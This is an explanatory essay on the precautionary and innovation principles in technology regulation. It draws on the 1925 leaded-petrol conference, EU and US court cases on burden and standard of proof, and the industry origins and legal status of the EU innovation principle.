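# The innovation principle and the precautionary principle in technology law

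## What do the two principles say?

The precautionary principle and the innovation principle guide governments that must regulate a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is not a reason to delay protective measures. Under the innovation principle, which European industry proposed in 2013, officials should assess how each policy or law they make would affect innovation. People usually set the two against each other in disputes over genetically modified crops, chemicals, crypto-assets and artificial intelligence. The underlying problem is older than either name, and an American dispute in the 1920s involved most of the same issues.

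### Leaded petrol, 1925

On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought industrialists, doctors, health officials and trade unionists to Washington to discuss tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stopped car engines from knocking. This let manufacturers build engines that compressed the fuel harder and got more work out of it. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive, told the meeting that three cubic centimetres of it would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

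Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*, their 1985 history of the dispute, that in October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 more fell severely ill. Those men had handled the concentrated fluid, and nobody knew how exhaust from the diluted fuel would affect people in the street. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year if all American petrol contained the additive, but said he was unsure whether this would poison anyone. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought the day's evidence showed a hazard but would not say how severe it was.

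Cumming had no federal power to ban anything, but states and cities could impose bans. New York City had already used that power, and many other health departments were waiting for advice. Howard argued that only "proof of the facts" could justify stopping the product, while Aub argued that someone must first prove it was not poisonous. They had heard the same evidence that day but disagreed about who had to prove what.

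### Risk, uncertainty and two ways to be wrong

Decision theorists classify situations by how much the decision-maker knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, we know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, we know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only vague ones. Under ignorance, we do not know all the possible outcomes.

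When probabilities are available, people also use "risk" to mean a quantity, usually probability times harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is then a risk of ten expected deaths, which a regulator can weigh against a benefit. Cumming could not make this calculation because, although doctors had known for a century what lead does to the body, nobody knew how likely a pedestrian was to breathe in a given dose.

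The benefits were uncertain too. The Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) makes this point about such situations in general in *Does the precautionary principle need to be supplemented?* (2019). Howard's 50 per cent was a forecast, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, added that chemists there knew of other substances that might stop the knock. If so, the benefit of lead was only its advantage over the next best additive, which is much less than the benefit of knock-free engines.

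A regulator who decides under uncertainty can make two kinds of error: restricting something that turns out to be safe (a false positive) or permitting something that turns out to be harmful (a false negative). Given the same evidence, a stricter rule leads to fewer false negatives but more false positives. Only better evidence reduces both.

A false positive in 1925 would have wasted fuel and, according to a naval officer at the conference, deprived the Navy of its only satisfactory aviation fuel. The actual error was a false negative. Producers resumed adding lead after a brief pause, and by the 1970s and 1980s drivers in virtually every country were burning leaded petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, attributes millions of premature deaths to the practice and notes that no level of lead is known to be safe. Supporters of precaution often cite this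 case, but it was picked with hindsight and doesn't show how often false positives occur.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

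This is a modest commitment. It applies only to grave threats and to measures worth their cost, and it only stops a government from using a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay. A government can still leave a product on sale because control would be too expensive or because it finds the threat implausible. Principle 15 also does not assign anyone the burden of proof, so a health department might still have to make the whole case for a restriction, though on evidence that falls short of certainty. In 1925, Principle 15 would have ruled out the argument that Surgeon General Cumming must wait for full proof, but it would have left him free to recommend either course on other grounds.

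In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) hosted 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, where they agreed on a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the text. The group wanted governments and companies to take precautions where an activity threatens people's health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also wanted whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof. The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving what had injured them.

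Unlike the Rio version, the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness. The Wingspread group added a duty to examine alternatives, including taking no action. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial poisons, had pressed for the same thing at a conference in 1925. She reminded the conference that British chemists had found a substitute for a toxic solvent in the coating of fighter planes during a war, after twelve deaths.

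Lawyers have since defined the strong principle more precisely. Sachs (2011), a leading defender, restores the word "serious" in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He defines the principle as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, which the proponent of the activity has the burden of overcoming. Sunstein (2003), a leading critic, wants to reject the strong principle altogether in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, but he agrees that its central element is a burden of proof on whoever creates the potential risk.

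The precautionary principle leaves open how much proof is enough. SEHN wrote that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness", and hardly any product would pass if a legislature took that literally. Sachs denies that the principle requires eliminating all risk, and would count a law as strong precaution even if the proponent only had to show that benefits outweigh costs. Both laws would put the burden of proof on the proponent, but the second would let far more products through.

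### The innovation principle

Under the innovation principle, whenever officials consider a policy or regulation, they should assess and address its impact on innovation. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* reproduces the 2013 letter from an industry-linked think tank that states the principle in similar words. The ECNH quotes a shorter version from a 2018 European Commission report, under which the impact on innovation "is fully assessed" whenever the EU develops policy and legislation.

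This duty requires the people who write the rule to gather information, much as an impact assessment (the study of expected costs and benefits that accompanies a proposed law) already does. The innovation principle does not settle who loses if evidence about a product's danger is missing. If it had bound Surgeon General Cumming, he would have had to estimate the fuel and engine performance that the country would forgo during a suspension of sales. He would still have had to choose between Howard and Aub afterward.

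A duty to "address" effects on innovation requires slightly more than a duty to "assess" them, because an official who finds a large loss has to respond somehow, possibly with a lighter rule. The Commission's research department went further and described the innovation principle as a tool for designing legislation that gives innovation the best possible conditions to flourish, a definition the OECD also records. A legislature that shared this aim could make regulators prove harm before they act, but it would have to write that burden into the law, because a duty to study the effects on innovation does not include it.

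### Burden, standard and default

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from the phrase "burden of proof", which covers both the duty to supply evidence and the duty to persuade the decision-maker. People also use it for the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be) and the default (what the law allows while nothing has been proved either way). In 1925 the participants argued over all four.

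They argued about the supply of evidence because the Public Health Service had no money for a study and General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. Rosner and Markowitz found that in June 1924 the company secured the right to comment on the Bureau's manuscripts before publication, and that two months later the new Ethyl corporation asked for and got the right to approve them. The Bureau's preliminary report cleared the fuel but reassured few of its critics. At the conference, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had the final resolution amended so that only public money would fund the next investigation. A law can require a company to pay for evidence while forbidding it to control that evidence.

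The side with the duty to persuade loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Howard placed that duty on those who feared the fuel, while Aub placed it on those who sold it.

Burnham asked that the company stop until someone had "proved conclusively" that leaded petrol was safe, which is about the highest standard possible. The committee of experts that Cumming appointed after the conference applied a different standard. In seven months it examined 252 men, including drivers and garage hands who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and factory workers with known exposure to lead dust. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations governed its distribution and use. This answered Howard's question, whether anyone had proved a danger, but it would have been a poor answer to Aub's, and the committee itself warned that longer experience might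 yet reveal chronic disease. The same examinations that supported permission under Howard's burden of proof would have supported refusal under Aub's.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can also change independently. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based rule on lead in petrol. The agency still had the burden of proof, but according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, it read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. A regulator that must prove harm under a lenient standard may restrict more than one that requires companies to prove safety under a lenient standard.

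The delegates argued longest that day about the default. Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, moved that sales stop until the committee reported. Francis Patterson, an industrial physician from Pennsylvania, wanted that clause removed, arguing that if nobody sold the fuel, there would be no exposed workers to examine. Haven Emerson of Columbia University replied that the committee could run its tests without general retail sales resuming. The delegates never settled the point. Ethyl had already suspended sales voluntarily, and Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference demanding it. The final resolution only endorsed the company's decision as wise.

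### Three existing defaults

Premarket approval and liability after harm set opposite defaults. Premarket approval bars anyone from selling a product until an authority accepts the evidence for it, while liability after harm lets the maker sell freely but requires it to pay if someone later proves harm. American law uses both. Each row of the table is a simplification. For instance, some software for medical use needs clearance before it can be sold.

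| Product | Default | Who must persuade | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines | No general sale; supervised trials only | The manufacturer | That the drug is safe and effective for its stated use |
| Ordinary consumer goods | Sale first, liability after | The injured buyer, or an agency seeking a ban or recall | For the buyer, usually that a defect caused the injury; for the agency, that the risk is unacceptable |
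| Most software | Sale or free release first | The user who sues, or an agency | Much as for goods, though licence terms often limit what a user can claim |

Sachs cites the review of new drugs as an existing example of strong precaution in a country where agencies must usually prove unacceptable risk before restricting anything. Drug companies still develop new products under this system, though that does not mean approval costs them nothing.

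Liability works only if victims can tell what hurt them. Henderson described hat-makers in Danbury, Connecticut, whose hands shook so badly from mercury that they could not lift a glass of water, yet whose doctors failed to recognise the cause. Once physicians learned to diagnose it and testified, insurers had to pay, the cost fell back on the manufacturers, and conditions began to improve. Henderson guessed that 999 in a thousand ordinary doctors would miss slight lead poisoning from inhaled fumes. Premarket approval requires learning the effects of wide use before it happens, a difficulty Patterson raised. Medicine partly solves this with trials, which expose a few people under supervision.

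A legislature that can answer the four questions separately doesn't have to choose between precaution and innovation. It can allow a product to be sold but require the seller to produce safety data every year, or require approval for one use and not for another. The OECD imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well refuse because of global warming, ignoring the enormous gains in living standards. The OECD suggests small pilots instead, or permission with a periodic review of the effects. Similar arrangements were available in 1925. New York State had forbidden the concentrated fluid and allowed the diluted fuel under conditions. Henderson read Nicoll's resolution as stopping sales to the public but allowing supply to aircraft and test garages. Cumming's committee proposed permitting the fuel under regulations,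 with the government continuing publicly funded research as more cars burned it. The fuel was permitted, but the publicly funded research never happened, and the country relied on the Ethyl corporation and the scientists it employed for the studies that followed.

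## How much precaution do EU and US law require?

The European Union has written the precautionary principle into its treaties. The United States has no such general rule, only separate statutes that differ in how much proof they require from regulators. The law on both sides is too mixed to show that Europe is cautious about new risks and America is not, as people often infer. The EU attaches conditions to precaution, including an examination of costs, while one US statute on food additives bans some products without any weighing of costs or other considerations.

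### The treaty and the Commission's conditions

Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle, which the treaty does not define. Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action" when it prepares that policy.

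The precautionary principle applies beyond environmental policy. In *Mathieu Blaise and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it also governs measures to protect human health under the EU's farm policy and single-market rules, and that the EU legislature must comply with it when writing rules for the sale of pesticides. An EU law can therefore be challenged as too lax, but the court will intervene only if the legislature has made a manifest error.

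Most of the practical detail comes from the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote it after national ministers asked for guidelines in April 1999. The Communication does not have the force of a statute, but in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, accepted that EU institutions may set themselves guidelines in this way.

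Before anyone invokes the principle, officials must have identified a possible harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated the available data as fully as they can. The principle applies if this still leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Politicians then decide whether society should accept the risk. They may decide to do nothing, or to fund research or warn the public instead of restricting the product. If they do restrict it, the Commission set these conditions:

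- The measure should be proportional to the level of protection the EU has chosen. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response, but no measure should aim at zero risk.
- It should treat comparable situations alike.
- It should resemble the measures already in force in similar areas where the data are complete.
- Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
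- They should review the measure as the science develops.
- The measure may make a company responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The examination of costs covers the short and long term, and it should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. Officials can also consider matters that are hard to price, such as whether the public will accept an option, and they must give public health more weight than economic considerations. Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reports that the European Environmental Bureau, an umbrella network of environmental groups, appealed to the Commission in late January not to let financial concerns restrain the principle. The Commission published its text, including the cost condition, a week later.

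A measure subject to review has no fixed expiry date. It stays in force for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society, which could be decades. As a safeguard, research must continue during that time. The Commission noted that, for food and animal or plant health measures under world trade rules, governments should not be able to use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

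The Commission also refused to make producers prove safety as a general rule. EU law already requires this proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. A particular precautionary measure can move that burden to the producer. The EU's general principle is therefore closer to the Rio Declaration than to Wingspread, and the stronger version applies only where a specific law adopts it.

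### How much evidence is enough?

The leading case on the evidence needed for precaution concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to promote growth. Doctors treated human infections with related antibiotics, the streptogramins. Danish scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the whole family of drugs and that this resistance would pass to people. Denmark banned the additive, and in December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, withdrew EU authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the decision.

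Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's own advisers had not supported a ban. In July 1998 the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify prohibiting it. It said a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied that the study added no new information.

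According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the judges held that EU institutions must obtain a scientific assessment from excellent, independent and transparent experts before restricting a product as a precaution. Even if the data are too thin to complete the assessment, the experts must use the best available data and the most recent international research, and must give officials enough information to judge whether the risk exceeds what society should accept.

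The judges then held that the Council needed sufficient scientific indications that the risk was real, and they pointed to three studies linking the use of virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans. The Council could not rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", but it did not need conclusive evidence that resistance was spreading to people or would make them ill, because a principle meant to prevent harm would be pointless if officials had to wait for the harm to appear.

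The objection to acting on purely hypothetical risks is that science can almost never prove that a product carries no risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance noted that nobody can show that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future risk. If a regulator could insist on zero risk, or act on every danger that nobody had ruled out, it could ban whatever it liked without a study.

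The judges also considered the Council's disagreement with the scientific committee. They held that scientific advisers inform a decision but do not make it, because they are neither elected nor accountable to a parliament. An institution may reject their opinion, but its reasons must be of at least an equal scientific level. The Council had met this standard partly by relying on the committee's own analysis. The judges were more troubled that nobody had obtained a proper opinion on the rat study, and excused this only because the institutions already knew enough to interpret it.

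Once the evidence passed this test, politicians could decide how much risk to accept, and the judges checked only for manifest errors. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully and that new antibiotics might replace any that failed. The judges answered that resistance is virtually irreversible and that the EU could reasonably want to keep as many working antibiotics as possible. Pfizer also objected to the cost of the ban. The court treated cost-benefit analysis as one form of the proportionality test and found that the ban passed it.

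These procedural requirements do constrain regulators, but they call for fairly little evidence. In the *Alpharma* case, decided on the same day, the court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics even though the Commission had never asked the committee about it. An EU regulator can usually restrict a product that its own scientists would have left on sale if it has some credible studies and explains its reasoning, but it cannot act on a worry alone.

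### Who supplies the safety data?

Virginiamycin was already on the market, so the Council had to justify removing it. For a new pesticide, the company that wants to sell it in the EU must instead show beforehand that it is safe. The *Blaise* case tested whether the EU's pesticide approval rules are precautionary enough.

In September 2016 Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people went into shops in the Ariège, in southern France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. When prosecutors charged them, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was valid, given that applicants run the safety tests on their own products and might present the results in a biased way.

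The Court of Justice upheld the regulation. It reasoned that applicants must supply the test data because they bear the burden of proving that their product is not harmful. In the court's view, this serves precaution because no pesticide is presumed harmless.

To guard against bias, the authorities may not rely on a study unless the applicant shows that a reliable institution carried it out using accepted scientific methods. They must also consider independent research that might contradict the company's results, and must not automatically give the company's studies more weight. They must reject the application if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is high, since the evidence must rule out, in the light of current knowledge, the risk that the product causes cancer or poisoning over the long term. The authorities can reopen an approval at any time if new findings cast doubt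 on it.

However, the regulation does not require anyone to repeat the company's tests independently, and the judges did not think the precautionary principle required it. The company therefore still runs most of the experiments. The court also judged only the rules, not whether the authorities had followed them when they approved glyphosate, and it declined to let complaints about that one approval decide the validity of the whole system.

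### American law, statute by statute

American agencies get their powers from individual statutes, and courts interpret each statute on its own terms. Two cases decided four years apart show how much the outcome can depend on the statute.

The first case concerned leaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in annual steps. It acted under the Clean Air Act, which allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation, whose predecessor had defended the additive in 1925, argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm. A panel of judges agreed that the evidence was inadequate and struck the rules down as arbitrary and capricious, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975).

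In 1976, the full D.C. Circuit reversed that result by a single vote in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority called the provision a "precautionary statute" under which regulation should come before the harm. It read "endanger" to mean put at risk, so the EPA could act as soon as it found a significant risk. A small chance of a grave injury could count as much as a larger chance of a mild one. The agency also did not have to show that lead from petrol was poisoning anyone by itself, only that it added significantly to the lead people were already absorbing from other sources. Congress endorsed this reading in 1977 by changing the wording to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

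The second case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had little evidence about harm at the old limit, so it assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

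In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA must first show that workers more likely than not face a significant risk at the existing exposure level. Otherwise, the agency could impose enormous costs to remove trivial or imaginary risks. The European judges later had much the same worry about zero risk. OSHA could still act without certainty, relying on reputable scientific opinion and cautious assumptions, so long as it reached a finding about the actual exposure.

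Only four of the nine justices supported the core of that opinion. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarises the separate views, including Justice Powell's view that a standard's costs must also bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that idea for toxic substances at work. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must set the most protective feasible standard, without comparing costs and benefits. So the American workplace statute makes it harder to start regulating than EU law does, but then allows less consideration of cost.

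Both American decisions require a significant risk, but the judges differed in how readily they accepted the agency's conclusion that one existed. In *Ethyl* they deferred to an EPA judgment that combined several inconclusive kinds of evidence, while in the benzene case they wanted a finding about a specific dose. OSHA did the extra analysis and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. The benzene ruling therefore left workers without a justified protection for most of a decade, though it would have spared industry an unnecessary expense if the analysis had not supported the limit.

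The strictest American rule is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960. The law makes no exception for small doses or large benefits. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit refused to create one for a cosmetic dye, even though the FDA estimated the dye's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion.

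As recently as January 2025, the FDA relied on the Delaney Clause to withdraw approval of the food dye Red No. 3. The dye had caused tumours in male rats at high doses, although the agency said that the mechanism behind them does not occur in humans. EU law has long permitted the same dye in cocktail cherries. The clause applies only after a positive test, so suspicion alone is not enough. Its standard is then zero risk, which the Commission's guidelines say a precautionary measure should not aim for.

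### Is Europe really more cautious?

A few cases cannot show whether the EU or the US is stricter overall, since anyone can pick cases that support either answer. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) questions the common view that the EU regulates uncertain risks early while the US waits for evidence of harm.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave a more historical account, in which the United States was the more precautionary of the two in the 1970s and early 1980s and Europe has been since. In an essay published by the French policy institute IDDRI, he attributes the change to European regulatory failures, political developments and the growing role of the EU. The best-known failure was mad cow disease, which also led to one of the first important judgments on precaution. In 1998, the Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on British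 beef exports without requiring full proof of the danger to people.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested these claims on a random sample of 100 risks. They combined 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic work, into 2,878 distinct risks, ranging from crime and medicines to pollution and recreation, and drew the sample from these. Two researchers independently judged which side had the stricter rules on each sampled risk in every year from 1970 through 2004. They scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or an unclear case. A rule in a single US state or European country could count if it was earlier or stricter. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and gave less weight to scores they were unsure about.

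Over the whole period the average score was 0.04 with those weights and −0.02 without them, on a scale from −1 to +1. Neither figure differs from zero by a statistically significant amount. The histories of the individual risks varied a great deal:

| Which side had the stricter rules, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Neither, throughout | 33 |
| Europe, throughout | 11 |
| United States, throughout | 9 |
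| Changed in Europe's direction | 21 |
| Changed in the United States' direction | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

These results give Vogel some support. From about 1990 the average moved towards Europe, but only by the equivalent of three to six of the 100 risks switching sides. The full reversal that Vogel described, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, occurred for five risks, and the opposite reversal occurred for one.

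The study's method had several weaknesses. It found no information on 12 of the risks and scored them as ties, which makes Europe and the United States look more alike. It also had better access to old American rules than to old European ones, which could make the United States look stricter in the 1970s and so exaggerate the later shift. It compared written rules but not their enforcement, and it gave every risk equal weight, so a major dispute over food safety counted no more than a minor recreational hazard.

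That last point means both accounts could be partly right. Vogel wrote about prominent disputes, where Europe did become stricter, but a handful of those would barely change the average across a sample of 100 risks. That average does not support the claim that Europe is cautious in general. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book-length comparison, edited by Wiener and others, which similarly concluded that each side takes precautions selectively, against different risks. The 2005 data predate REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, and Congress's strengthening of the Toxic Substances Control Act, so they cannot show which side is stricter now.

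### Where costs already count

The treaty requires the EU to consider the costs of action, the Commission's guidelines repeat the requirement, and the courts will hear a complaint that a ban is disproportionate. Critics of European precaution often write as if it ignored the costs of restrictions, which misdescribes the law. These costs include useful products that a rule keeps off the market, so officials who follow the guidelines should already be counting them.

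However, the EU weighs risks against benefits much less when it applies a law than when it writes one. A pesticide maker, for example, ordinarily cannot make up for a danger to human health by showing that farmers need the product. And because judges look only for manifest errors, officials can do the weighing badly without losing in court. They are especially likely to overlook products that nobody has invented yet, since no company can complain about losing them.

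An innovation principle could direct officials to look for those missing products, which would improve an examination they already have to make. Giving lost innovation more weight against a threat to health would be a much bigger change, because the Commission and the EU courts currently put health first.

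## Where did the innovation principle come from, and what force does it have?

In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve large companies asked the European Union to adopt an innovation principle. The European Commission has since written it into the guidance officials use to prepare laws, and at least two EU laws mention it. But it has little legal force. The treaties do not contain it, and officials are free to ignore the guidance, as most appear to do.

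### A letter from twelve companies

Members of the European Risk Forum (ERF), a Brussels think tank financed by industry, devised the innovation principle. The chief executives of twelve companies later sent a letter about it to the presidents of the European Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament, a week before a summit on innovation. The companies included BASF, Bayer, Novartis, Philips, Syngenta, IBM's European arm and three with Dow in their names. Together the twelve spent €21 billion a year on research and development.

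They complained that officials were giving up a balanced approach for "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle and the avoidance of technological risk". According to *«Null-Risiko-Mentalität»* (2013), a summary by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, they had information technology, biotechnology and chemicals in mind. Blank, an early critic, wrote in *Innovation vs. Precaution* (2013) that the letter would have been much stronger with support from scientists. Environmental groups wrote to the same three presidents that week. Their letter, which Transport & Environment (2013) published, put the cost of environmental degradation at €1 trillion a year by 2050 if the EU took no further action.

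The chief executives attached a list of recommendations. According to Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *The Innovation Principle* (2013), they wanted lighter regulatory burdens, protection for confidential business information and a formal framework that set proportionality beside precaution. They also wanted the Commission's chief scientist to have the power to review how officials used scientific evidence. The confidentiality request matters because outsiders cannot check a company's own safety studies if it keeps them secret.

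There are two versions of the principle. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quoted the chief executives' version on the day they wrote, in an open letter titled *Looking for real transparency* (2013). That version applies "whenever precautionary legislation is under consideration". Kurt Bock, the head of BASF, used the same words three months later in the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014). But the legal scholars Reins and Ala-Lahti (2025), in *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (*Journal of Environmental Law*, volume 38, 2026), give a broader text as the ERF's original definition, covering any policy or regulatory decision.

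The evidence favors the narrow wording as the one in the letter, since an opponent quoted it at once and the head of one of the twelve companies repeated it. The ERF may have used both wordings. The difference matters because a principle that applied only to precautionary legislation would not have covered tax rules or patent laws, which can also discourage inventors. Under that wording, the innovation principle was only a counterweight to precaution, as its critics have always maintained.

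### How the principle entered EU documents

In November 2014, 22 chief executives wrote to Jean-Claude Juncker, the new president of the Commission, asking him to make the innovation principle an overarching priority of his term. In a 2018 history, Corporate Europe Observatory reconstructed much of what followed, using documents it obtained under freedom-of-information rules. The group is openly hostile to the principle, but for the most important stage it had a written chronology from the Dutch government, which had promoted the principle.

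Three business groups, including the ERF, set out a fuller proposal in June 2015. Their paper, BusinessEurope's *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), dropped the word "precautionary" and recommended that the EU institutions assess every policy or regulatory proposal for its effect on innovation. Under a suggested checklist, officials would ask, for instance, whether a rule would push companies into "defensive R&D", meaning research to keep existing products legal rather than to discover new ones. They would also compare the risks of a new product with those of the alternatives, including keeping things as they are. The Wingspread group had also wanted alternatives compared, but it hoped to find safer substitutes for dangerous products, whereas the business groups wanted regulators to notice the dangers of doing without new products.

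On the day the business groups' paper appeared, Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, asked in a speech how regulation could rest on an innovation principle as well as a precautionary one. A few months later, his department put the principle into a working document and cited only that paper as its source.

The Netherlands chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2016. Dutch officials wanted innovation to be a theme of their term and worked closely with the ERF. In April, it emerged that other governments hardly knew the innovation principle, so the business groups held a breakfast for their diplomats. Ministers endorsed the principle in the Council's conclusions of 26–27 May. Some governments had wanted the text to make clear that the precautionary principle kept its authority, and others objected. As a compromise, the Council "recalls the Precautionary Principle" in a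 footnote. Dutch officials said that naming the two principles side by side in the main text would have devalued the precautionary principle. The footnote changed nothing legally, because ministers cannot amend a treaty in their conclusions.

The precautionary principle has been part of France's constitution since 2005, and large industrial companies campaigned unsuccessfully for a constitutional principle of innovation to offset it. This would have put the two principles on an equal legal footing in France, which no EU document has done.

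The last major dispute was over Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. A draft of its founding law included a promise of "innovation-friendly regulation, through the continued application of the Innovation Principle", according to GMWatch's *Big business circles EU's consumer protections*, a repost of a POLITICO article. In *Precautionary principle under attack* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for the phrase to be deleted. Campaigners repeated the demand in a joint declaration in March 2019, which appears in Prescrire's *Last chance to safeguard citizens' protections* (2019). The adopted law still referred to the principle, and the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, welcomed it as one of the first to do so.

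The wording changed several times along the way:

| Version | When it applies | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of October 2013, as Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it | When they consider precautionary legislation | Take full account of the impact on innovation |
| ERF definition that Reins and Ala-Lahti call the original | When they consider any policy or regulatory decision | Assess and address the impact on innovation "as a driver for jobs and growth" |
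| Joint paper of June 2015 (BusinessEurope) | When EU institutions consider policy or regulatory proposals | Fully assess and address the impact |
| The Commission's working definition, as Reins and Ala-Lahti report it | When they design, implement or evaluate EU policy and law | Encourage innovation that serves the EU's environmental, social and economic goals, and anticipate new technology |

Besides changing the scope, the Commission's definition requires officials to ask first what an innovation is good for, so a product that damages the environment has a weaker claim to be considered. The business versions treat a new pesticide and a new solar cell alike, as innovations. None of the four versions shifts the burden of proof.

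### Is it law?

A principle can become EU law without appearing in a treaty. EU judges applied proportionality, under which a measure may not burden people more than its aim requires, before the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 codified it. In two cases from 1983, they also allowed protective measures under scientific uncertainty, years before the treaties mentioned the "precautionary principle". Reins and Ala-Lahti conclude from examples like these that a principle needs either a basis in the treaties or recognition by the courts, not just repeated mentions in policy papers. The innovation principle has neither, so they classify it as policy guidance. Pfizer could ask judges to annul the ban on its antibiotic as disproportionate, but a company has no comparable claim that the EU neglected innovation.

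Some people inside the Commission wanted to change this. In June 2016 the law professor Christian Calliess, then legal adviser to the Commission president's in-house think tank, published a strategic note that treated innovation as a political and legal principle. He later reissued it as a university paper. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained in *The “innovation principle” is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry* (2018) that the note proposed a legal basis for the principle without mentioning that industry had invented it.

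Scholars disagree about how many laws mention the innovation principle. Reins and Ala-Lahti count one legislative document and call it non-binding. At least two laws seem to mention it: Horizon Europe and the Net-Zero Industry Act, a 2024 law meant to expand clean-energy technology manufacturing in Europe. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the principle so far, reports that the Act calls for officials to use the principle whenever they prepare, review or revise policy initiatives. The Act was more than a year old when Reins and Ala-Lahti published, so their count looks incomplete, unless they were counting something narrower than mentions.

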